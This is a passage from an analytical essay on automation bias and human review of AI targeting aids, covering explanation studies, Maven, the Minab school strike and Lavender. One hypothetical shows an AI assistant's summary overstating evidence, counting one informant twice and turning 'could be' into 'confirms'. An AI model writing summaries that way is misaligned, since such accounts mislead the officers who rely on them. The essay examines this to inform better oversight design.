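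Even a faithful heatmap may do little to help an analyst spot wrong flags. In the earlier example, 19 of 68 flags were right. Suppose each flag comes with a perfectly faithful heatmap, and the highlighted area covers the vehicle, as it should, for 18 of the right flags and 44 of the wrong ones. An analyst who rejects every flag with an odd-looking map keeps 62 flags, of which 29% are right, compared with 28% before. If the map looked sensible for only ten of the wrong flags, 64% of the remaining flags would be right. When a classifier mistakes a bus for a launcher, a faithful map will probably cover the bus. The map is more revealing when the classifier has relied on the ground around the vehicle, as Shaya's radar networks did.

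Explaining a classification by showing similar cases has a related weakness. If the classifier confuses the bus with a launcher because it represents the two in much the same way, the closest matches it finds will probably be launchers. Showing the closest matching bus beside the closest matching launcher would at least give the analyst something to compare.

Reading also takes time. Ten seconds for each of 68 flags adds about 11 minutes, which is workable for an analyst with an afternoon but not for a Patriot crew with one minute. Puscas warns that explanation tools may increase an operator's workload in intense combat, and that most can still be understood mainly by machine-learning experts.

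### Experiments on explained advice

Many early experiments reported that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. For example, people looking for fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with explained advice, while the AI scored 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it raises their score, even if they catch none of its errors.

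Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or to answer law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and accuracy was 88% when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

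The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy there by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and so learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in a board-style game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, though people finished sooner. They may have finished sooner because checking had become easier or because they checked less.

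In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI advice. Heatmaps improved their accuracy only when the advice was right, and tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. However, Romeo and Conti searched for papers about over-reliance and cognitive bias, so they were likely to find cases where explanations failed. They also excluded conference papers, including the one by Bansal and colleagues.

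Müller's review, which was not limited to studies of over-reliance, found more mixed results. It covers 68 studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared giving people a map with giving them no explanation. Of these 47, 26 found that the maps helped, 14 that they hurt and 33 that they had no effect, with some studies reporting more than one result.

Maps usually helped people classify images themselves, as a targeting analyst does, only if the AI was right, but when people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answers, the maps helped mostly where it was wrong. The most consistent benefits were in finding bugs and biases. Even so, people who saw the maps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) correctly predicted a classifier's output only 61% of the time, and they did worse than chance at predicting its mistakes (47% for false alarms and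 37% for misses). Heatmaps probably suit engineers testing a classifier, who can compare hundreds of them, better than an analyst who has to identify one truck.

Explaining AI advice with similar cases has worked no better. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people advice with feature lists, examples, both, or no explanation, and found no sign that any of the explanations improved reliance. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw examples relied more on wrong advice.

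The encouraging results come mainly from tasks where checking was easy or people had independent knowledge to check against. In maze experiments that Romeo and Conti include, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to use and the task was hard. In another study, 40 students evaluating loans relied less on wrong predictions if they also received information about lending. By the same reasoning, an analyst could probably tell more quickly whether a truck is a launcher from a second photograph, taken from another angle, than from a heatmap of the first.

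Analysts' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between explanations and measures that make them think first. According to Romeo and Conti, people in Buçinca and colleagues' meal-planning experiment preferred explanations, although the other measures did more to stop them accepting wrong advice.

### An assistant compared with a dashboard

An operator can ask a language model questions instead of reading a chart. Nguyen and colleagues tested both approaches on 57 people with AI experience. Each reviewed the same 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones, and the software was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the software's verdicts. A second could also open a dashboard of explanations, including feature lists and a tool for changing inputs to see how the verdict changed. The third got the same underlying explanations in conversation with an assistant built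 on Meta's Llama 3.1.

The first, second and last rows of the table are the published averages. The other two follow from them if every final answer either accepted or rejected the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final answers that agreed with the verdict | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Right verdicts accepted (calculated) | 76% | 93% | 93% |
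| Wrong verdicts accepted (calculated) | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Right first judgements kept against a wrong verdict | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 70%, so the people with the assistant gained almost nothing from their own judgement. Both kinds of explanation persuaded people to accept correct verdicts. On the calculated figures, neither helped people reject wrong ones, and the assistant made them worse at it. People rated the assistant slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90).

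Each group had only about 19 people, who each saw at most six wrong verdicts, and the published tests compare all three groups together, not the assistant directly with the dashboard. The participants were reviewing past incidents, not directing fire. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably explain the evidence better. But Llama was used here to explain another program's verdict, and a more articulate explanation of a wrong verdict could be even more persuasive. A designer could instead prompt the model for reasons the verdict might be wrong.

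An assistant can also give reasons for its own conclusions. The model generates these reasons as additional text, and they may not match the computation that produced the conclusion.

### How a written summary misleads

Suppose an officer asks an assistant, "What evidence is there of a rocket launcher at the farm?" The files hold four reports:

- On Monday, an informant reports a launcher in the barn.
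- On Tuesday, an allied agency passes on the same informant's story without naming the source.
- Also on Tuesday, an analyst sees a long vehicle under a net and writes that it "could be" a launcher.
- On Wednesday, a second analyst identifies the vehicle as a well-drilling rig.

The assistant answers, "Multiple sources indicate a rocket launcher at the farm, and imagery from Tuesday confirms it." The sentence is clear, and every part traces back to a real report, but it omits the dissenting analyst, counts one informant as two sources, and changes "could be" to "confirms". The user asked only for evidence of a launcher, so the answer could leave out the drilling rig and still appear complete.

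Merging the sources distorts the odds. If one in 20 vehicles like this is a launcher, and the informant's report multiplies the odds of a launcher by four, the probability rises from 5% to 17%. An officer who treats the allied report as independent and equally strong evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 46%.

A wrong symbol on a shared map is easier to catch than an error in a written summary. Another operator can compare the symbol with a radar track or a flight plan, and it comes from a short list of possible symbols. A summary can leave out something important and still read as complete. Two officers who word their questions differently may also get different summaries, and neither will know what the other read. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures.

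### Language models in Maven

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that users can question the Maven Smart System in ordinary language. Using unpublished Palantir documents, CSIS describes three of the system's tools. Maven Threads works with documents users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can draw on an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code.

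A 2023 Palantir demonstration shows roughly how such tools might work. In its hypothetical scenario, an analyst asks about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and advances parts of the plan from the same window. A Palantir post from March 2026 describes Maven taking in another AI system's detections and passing them to an assistant that answers questions about them. With this setup, a classifier's mistake could reach an officer as the words "three launchers near the bridge", without the image, bounding box or confidence score that might have made the officer doubt it.

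Accounts of the 2026 strikes on Iran disagree about how much the language model, then Anthropic's Claude, contributed. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says it put intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, citing the Washington Post, says the system that contains Claude was used to suggest targets as well as to produce summaries. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether attacks are legal, but does not specify that the language model does this. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of target selection.

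Whether a model rewrites reports or suggests targets matters for the display. An officer can check a rewritten report for distortions by comparing it with the original, but a target the model suggests may have no single report behind it.

None of these accounts gives an error rate for the assistants or shows whether their summaries cite sources and preserve disagreements. CSIS quotes an unnamed official who credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, which is not evidence that they are accurate.

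### Citations, contrary evidence and refusal

Designers can address different faults in an assistant by making it cite a source for each claim, show contrary evidence by default, or refuse to answer when it has no source.

| Fault | Citation for each claim | Contrary evidence by default | Refusal without a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a dissenting report | No help, since an absent claim has no citation | Helps if the search finds the report | No help |
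| Counts one source twice | Helps if links lead to the original source | Little help | No help |
| States a guess as fact | Helps if the reader opens the source | Helps if other reports disagree | Helps only if nothing supports the guess |
| Follows the question's framing | Little help | Helps | No help |

Citations help only if someone reads the sources. If a summary makes ten claims and each takes 40 seconds to check, checking all ten takes nearly seven minutes. An officer with two minutes can check three, and if one of the ten is wrong, three random checks have a 30% chance of finding it. The interface could list the most important claims first (what the object is, where it is and when someone last saw it) and print the original sentence beside each. The officer could then see, without opening anything, that the summary says "confirms" where the source says "could be".

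Software can check that a quoted sentence appears in the cited report, but checking that the sentence supports the claim is harder. Two reports would need to carry the same source number to show that they came from the same informant. Agencies that protect their informants may be reluctant to share even a source number. If they don't share it, the assistant should mark the two reports as possibly related.

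However the officer worded the question, the software can run a second search for signs that the vehicle is something else. Bansal and colleagues tried a simple version of this by highlighting the words that favoured the AI's second-best answer as well as its first. In their pilot, this made explanations less likely to lead people to accept wrong advice. In the main study, it did not significantly change overall accuracy. A version that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure led people to agree with the unsure answers less often, but it did not significantly change overall accuracy either.

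*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* proposes similar tools on ethical grounds, including "defeaters", which are considerations that undercut a belief, and "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their reasons. If an assistant raised three weak objections to every target, officers would soon learn to skip them. It could instead cite any conflicting report by name, and state when its search found none.

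Refusal is the simplest of the three to enforce, because ordinary software can block any sentence without a source, rather than relying on the language model to flag unsupported claims. But a strict rule will also block sound inferences that combine several reports, and officers who get too many refusals may turn to a tool with weaker checks.

If an officer asks the assistant about civilians at a farm, the answer "no reports of civilians found" could mean that a drone watched for two days and saw nobody, or that nobody has looked. The assistant should state which records it searched and when someone last observed the farm.

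## Target lists, the age of their data and the time to approve

An officer who has to approve a thousand targets by tomorrow cannot wait for an answer about most of them or read the supporting reports, as an officer asking about one farm could. The quality of each approval then depends on how old the evidence for that target is and how many minutes the officer has to review it.

### What an entry inherits

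A target list is a database that people build over years. Someone classifies a site as a naval compound from the images and reports available at the time, and the site keeps that category until someone changes it. Years later, one planner selects the site for a campaign, another matches it to a missile, and a lawyer and a commander review the result. Each accepts the category from the person before. If the site has changed since it was classified, they can all do their jobs correctly and still approve an attack on the wrong target.

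If a site has a probability *r* of changing its use in any year, the probability that it has changed within *t* years of the last real check is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table uses 1% a year purely as an illustration.

| Years since anyone really checked | Sites that have changed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 49 |
| 7 | 68 |
| 10 | 96 |
| 20 | 182 |

A commander who spot-checks the list can miss a problem of this size. If every entry is seven years old, a check of 20 entries will find no errors about one time in four.

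The date on an entry can also mislead. If an analyst reopens the file in January 2026 and confirms the category from the 2019 image, the file gets a review date of January 2026, although its evidence is seven years old. Entries can inherit a category from their surroundings too. When an analyst labels a whole compound as military, every building inside the boundary gets that label and keeps it even if someone later walls off part of the compound and opens a clinic there.

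### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours, so finishing in a day would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review them all in under six hours.

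In ten minutes, a reviewer can open the newest satellite image, compare it with the old one and search for other records of the site. Twenty seconds is enough to read the category and look at one picture, so a reviewer who works that fast is mostly checking that the file is complete.

In exercises, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the work of more than 2,000. In one eight-hour shift, the cell would have 160 working hours, or just under ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets if it did nothing else. The 2,000 people would have had 16 hours per target, though they spent much of that time copying data between systems.

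Most of the review of a fixed target can happen before the day of the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice, based on interviews with former military officials. US Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers check the chosen targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Time runs short when the order to prepare a very large attack arrives only days ahead.

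A headquarters can also use the same review hours better by giving more time to entries with old evidence. If 200 of the 1,000 entries rest on old evidence, reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of those and five minutes on each of the other 800, which still totals about 167 hours. To do this, they need a screen that sorts the list by the age of the evidence, not by priority or time to strike.

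### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff had just learned the war had begun and were sending pupils home. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, cites a Red Crescent doctor who said the second missile hit the area where staff had taken pupils for shelter.

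The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to CNN reporting summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A visual investigation carried in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had been easy to find online for years.

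American records still listed the school building as military. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Gizmodo, citing the Times, adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. At least two other intelligence databases also lack that link. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years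 late. Several people reviewed the building over the years, but nobody updated the entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, about three years after the fence went up, and should have shown a separated site. The age of the label may therefore matter more than the age of the image. Someone who opens an image to confirm the label "naval facility" may not look for signs of another use, such as a playground.

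Published death tolls differ, partly because Iranian officials later revised their own.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Earlier Iranian count | 168 | Varies between reports |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The early figure comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. Airwars records the two later Iranian counts. The prosecutor's 156 dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, though many articles say the school was for girls. Many victims could be identified only by DNA. Airwars identified all 157 people in its own count by name, and that count is probably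 the best minimum.

### Warnings that people ignored and a warning that never came

In July 2026, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab's summary, the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets. One source said officials understood the mistake within days because "it was obviously old info".

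In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The fullest summary is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration. The findings it relays name outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI together, though its headline mentions only AI. Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, agrees on this.

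Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first claim is fair as a statement about who maintains the database. But if some users thought the software checked for stale data, the interface had left them with a false belief that was partly the maker's job to correct. A line on each entry reading "age of evidence not checked" would have corrected that belief.

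The CNN and Bloomberg accounts could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. One describes warnings that people ignored, while the other describes people waiting for a warning. The target-development platform and Maven may be separate programs with different users. Or the platform may have warned about an entry's age, while the staff expected Maven to detect that the evidence contradicted the label. If no warning appeared, the software needs one, but adding another will do little if warnings appeared on hundreds of entries and people had learned to click past them.

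Accepting the label because Maven showed no warning would count as automation bias only if the staff could have found evidence that the label was wrong. A recent satellite image or a web search would have provided that evidence, but with minutes for each target, few people would have looked for it.

### Whether people or AI were at fault

In the first weeks many commentators blamed AI, but Albergotti's sources rejected this. They said that the compound would have been on the list long before the war, and that people had put it there and failed to notice the changes. Officials also told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare images pixel by pixel and search the internet. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups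 Minab with the American strikes on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on misidentified individuals in Afghanistan in 2021, which killed ten civilians.

They are almost certainly right about the origin of the error. No published account describes a classifier or language model labelling the school as a naval building. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a model that ranks or proposes entries from a list can only pass on a label that someone else assigned.

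The source of the error does not explain why nobody caught it. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the site for computer-vision analysis, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested that analysis here. That safeguard depends on a reviewer first noticing an anomaly. The pace that Maven made possible left less time to notice one, and Maven's reputation may have made looking for one seem less necessary. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg reported the staff's expectations of Maven, so his sources were addressing the early accusation and not the later one.

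Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths had often come "from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up that error. His explanation fits Minab better than either verdict. Most of the staff who might have challenged the assumption had also gone. According to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90% and Central Command's team from ten people to one, and that no member of the team had reviewed the site.

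### An unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. Lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News, a small outlet, relays this report in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and adds, citing CNN, that nobody had ever ordered the standard intelligence review. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, drawing on the same CNN story, makes the weaker claim that the review was delayed.

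Crust News reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Until the Pentagon publishes, nearly everything known about the screens and warnings comes from anonymous officials, some of whom have reason to shift blame away from their own office.

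Palantir has since added a function to Maven that, according to Bloomberg, will "re-review underlying intelligence" for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people missed. Some staff had reportedly believed Maven already did something close to this. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company as now focusing on civilian protection. The Pentagon has announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder sees as a step towards automatic cross-checks. But as of July, no rule required the military to pause and call in an independent auditor after grave civilian harm, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

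The re-review function could help, but reviewers will probably look less hard at the entries it passes.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claim about rushed approvals concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to score people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. By this account, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had reportedly adopted the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct.

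Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list had no real link to an armed group, or only a loose one.

Checking for a man's voice or name could not have found most of these errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and ten of those 100 belong to women. The check removes those ten, leaving 90 wrong names among 990, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. Longer reviews would not have helped if reviewers had made only the same check.

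The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, that the program is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Part of the dispute is over wording, since software that cross-references sources could well produce a score. The main disagreement is over whether analysts actually examined each target independently. The army's rules and six officers' memories are different kinds of evidence, and neither settles what happened across thousands of approvals. A log of how long each file stayed open and which sources the analyst read would come much closer to settling it.

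Later reporting supports the general account more than the exact figures. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel had used up much of its pre-war database of vetted targets within days and turned to an unproven AI system to find new ones. It also found that forces sometimes struck several hours after last locating the target. The Washington Post reported the same month on a debate inside the military about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. The 20-second figure still comes from one officer's description of his own work, and the 10% figure from one internal sample, so neither is a measured average for the campaign.

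The data behind the Minab and Lavender errors went out of date at different rates. A building's category may take years to become outdated, while a person's location can change in minutes, so a display that uses one age limit for both will be useless for one of them.

### Whether a human approval makes the judgement human

Defenders of these systems often answer such worries by saying that the judgement remains human because a person gives final approval for every strike. Albergotti found no sign that the US military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process.

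The argument moves from control to judgement without showing how one leads to the other. A person who has to press the button controls whether the missile flies. To judge the target, that person also needs to see the grounds for and against the attack, have time to weigh them, and be free in practice to refuse.

The approval at Minab fails the first condition, whoever gave it, because the grounds for rejecting the target were in a tool that the target database couldn't read. A reviewer who saw only the database entry could have approved an attack on a school in good faith, and ten more minutes with that entry would have changed nothing. As for review time, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows in which operators review intelligence are "exceedingly small". The third condition is the hardest to assess from outside. A reviewer may have the authority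 to reject a target but avoid doing so if a rejection requires a written justification, delays a plan with a fixed hour or lowers a number that the commander reports each evening. Feldstein thinks that leaders have confused pace and scale with victory, and in a headquarters that does this, rejecting a target looks like a failure to deliver.

The person who gives final approval need not meet all three conditions personally, but someone who examined the site must meet them, and the approver must be able to see that this happened. Requiring the approver to meet all three is arguably too high a standard for any large organisation. A surgeon relies on a laboratory result without repeating the test. Commanders have always relied on files that others prepared, and nobody called their decisions inhuman.

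At Minab, each person could reasonably think that someone else had made sure the data was current. The analyst had recorded the change in 2019. Later reviewers could assume that the database was up to date, and some staff apparently assumed that Maven would flag it if it wasn't. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is an optional step called target vetting. One former senior official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is still not publicly known whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

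A harder case is the captain with one minute to decide about an approaching aircraft. He can't be given more time, but that doesn't mean a machine should decide for him. In such cases people have already made most of the judgments by writing the rules of engagement, setting the thresholds and designing the screen, so an inquiry should examine those choices as well. Lack of time doesn't excuse a hurried approval of a planned strike on a building, because the building will still be there the next day.

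An officer's approval can still stop an error, but recording his name on the decision can also do harm. If he couldn't see the evidence he signed for, the armed force has someone to blame and learns little about the database.

### Faster work and civilian harm in Somalia

Palantir's Shyam Sankar said planning for the Iran campaign took "a fraction of the time" of earlier conflicts, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. Fox News' *Palantir executive reveals how US-Iran conflict spotlights use of AI in warfare* reports that he said in another interview that AI also reduces collateral damage. That is a stronger claim than the one by CSIS, that speed does not reduce rigour.

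*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyses American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The study, published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, found that civilian harm rose after the algorithms were introduced and found no evidence that AI reduced it.

The second finding is firmer. A rise after December 2017 doesn't show that Maven caused it, because much else was changing. In March 2017 President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the limits on strikes. US Africa Command declared 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. With 80% more strikes, total civilian deaths would have risen by a fifth even if each strike had killed a third fewer civilians on average. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars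 of the time, which suggests that the rules may have had more influence than the software. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms in any way is still classified, so nobody outside can compare strikes with and without them.

These objections apply equally to the claim that AI has made strikes more precise. To support that claim, a force would have to publish civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, under the same rules and in similar places, and none has. The US military may not be able to produce these figures. After a strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson told Airwars that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

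A case from Syria shows how a rapid attack can harm civilians even when the detector makes no error. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi identifies the people in the vehicle as farm labourers going home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Shabibi is right, the software found a vehicle, and a detection test would have counted this as a correct detection. Commanders then had very little time to find out who was inside.

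### Showing where an entry came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and who last checked it. Most target summaries leave this record in the underlying file. A provenance display puts it beside the category, as in this invented entry.

| Line on the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Naval barracks, assigned in 2011 with the rest of the compound |
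| Evidence for it | One satellite image, March 2019 |
| Last review | January 2026, from the same 2019 image |
| Newest image available | Nine days old, not yet compared |
| Notes in other systems | One, from 2021: new wall and second gate |
| Public listings within 100 metres | One clinic |
| Software involved | Ranked by version 4.2; no check for stale evidence |

A reviewer with 20 seconds could see from the second and third lines that the recent review added nothing, and from the next three that someone should look again. The last line would let a later inquiry establish what the software did, which the military apparently can't do now. The fifth line is the most expensive because it needs a connection between databases owned by different agencies. Without that connection, the screen can't show notes from the other systems, but it could at least list the systems it hasn't searched.

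Targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target-list entries with services like Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A check like this would have been enough in Minab. But an enemy could register a clinic at every barracks, so a public listing should prompt a check and not remove the target by itself.

Showing the date of the data helps only people who read it, so the system can also make each category expire. After a set period, the label on the screen goes back to "unknown" until someone confirms it from new evidence. The period should depend on how fast the object can change. A runway might keep its label for several years, a building in a town for one year, and a parked launcher for minutes. Major construction or a change of ownership nearby could end the period early.

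Checking the list in peacetime takes less work than one might expect. If a command keeps 10,000 buildings on its list and spends 30 minutes checking each one every year, the checks take 5,000 hours a year, or the work of about three people. If it waits until the day before an attack, checking even 1,000 entries would take 500 hours, and no one will have that time.

A forced re-check goes further than an expiry date. The software blocks an expired entry from the strike list until an analyst has opened a recent image next to the old one and recorded what has changed. If CNN's sources are right, busy people could dismiss the warnings in the target-development platform, and did so at Minab. A block is harder to ignore, but it needs an exception because a commander may sometimes need to strike before anyone can obtain a new image. The exception could require a named senior officer and a reason,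 and the commander's summary could state how many of the day's targets had used it. A commander who sees "1,000 targets, 140 with expired evidence" is more likely to ask about the 140 than one who sees 1,000 identical symbols.

People under pressure will still find ways round a block. An analyst with 60 expired entries and an hour left can open each pair of images, type "no change" and move on. The software could require a task that involves looking at the new image, such as marking the entrances on it. This takes perhaps a minute, and even an analyst who marks a gate on the wrong side of a wall has to look closely enough to find the wall.

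Automatic comparison of images could reduce the load. In the earlier example of 1,000 seven-year-old entries, if the software flagged 90% of the 68 that have changed and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, analysts would receive about 247 flags. At 30 minutes each, these would take 124 of the 167 hours, leaving just over three minutes for each of the other 753 entries. The flags would lead careful analysts to about 61 of the changed sites. The other seven would be among the unflagged entries, which reviewers would have the least time to check and the most reason to assume the software had already checked.

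## How to test an interface together with its operators

A program that compares old and new images of 1,000 target sites might find 61 of the 68 that have changed. That figure doesn't show how many of the 68 would still end up on a strike list, because reviewers may dismiss correct flags and will probably look less closely at unflagged sites. A classifier's accuracy has the same limitation, because engineers usually measure it without a display, a deadline or a tired analyst.

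### When the team does worse than its software

Signal detection theory puts the classifier, the person and the two together on one scale. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well a detector separates hostile objects from harmless ones:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 95% gives 1.645. Rates below 50% give the matching negative values, so 5% gives −1.645. A detector that flags hostile and harmless objects at the same rate has a *d*′ of zero.

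Response bias is how readily a detector calls things hostile, regardless of its skill at telling hostile objects from harmless ones. A common measure is *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. It is zero when the share of hostile objects the detector misses equals the share of harmless objects it wrongly flags, and positive when the detector is biased against flagging.

The difference between sensitivity (*d*′) and response bias (*c*) matters when testers compare displays. A classifier with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a *d*′ of 3.29 and a *c* of 0. One with 80% hits and 1% false alarms has a *d*′ of 3.17 and a *c* of 0.74. The second classifier has almost the same ability as the first but flags an object only on much stronger evidence. A new display could make operators more cautious in the same way without helping them tell a bus from a launcher, and testers who counted only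 false alarms would record an improvement.

The table shows an aid, a person, and the person using the aid.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | Result for 1,000 objects, 20 of them hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 19 found, 49 false alarms |
| Person alone | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 16 found, 196 false alarms |
| Person with aid | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 18 found, 98 false alarms |

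The team finds fewer targets than the aid alone and raises twice as many false alarms. Someone who compared only the second and third rows would miss this and judge the aid a success, because it halves the person's false alarms.

This can happen even when the person catches many of the aid's mistakes. If the aid gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the person corrects 20 of the 50 errors but changes 70 right answers to wrong ones, the team ends with 900 right. The person has caught 40% of the aid's errors, but only 20 of the 90 changes were improvements.

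The display also limits how good the team can become. If half the objects are hostile, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the two detectors err independently, then the team's *d*′ can reach at most about 3.38 when the person sees only the aid's yes or no. If the display shows the aid's underlying score and the person weighs it perfectly, the limit rises to √(3.29² + 1.68²), or 3.70, which cuts false alarms from 4.5% to 3.2% and misses by a similar amount. Real operators will fall short of both limits because people don't weigh evidence perfectly and are often fooled by the same images as the machine.

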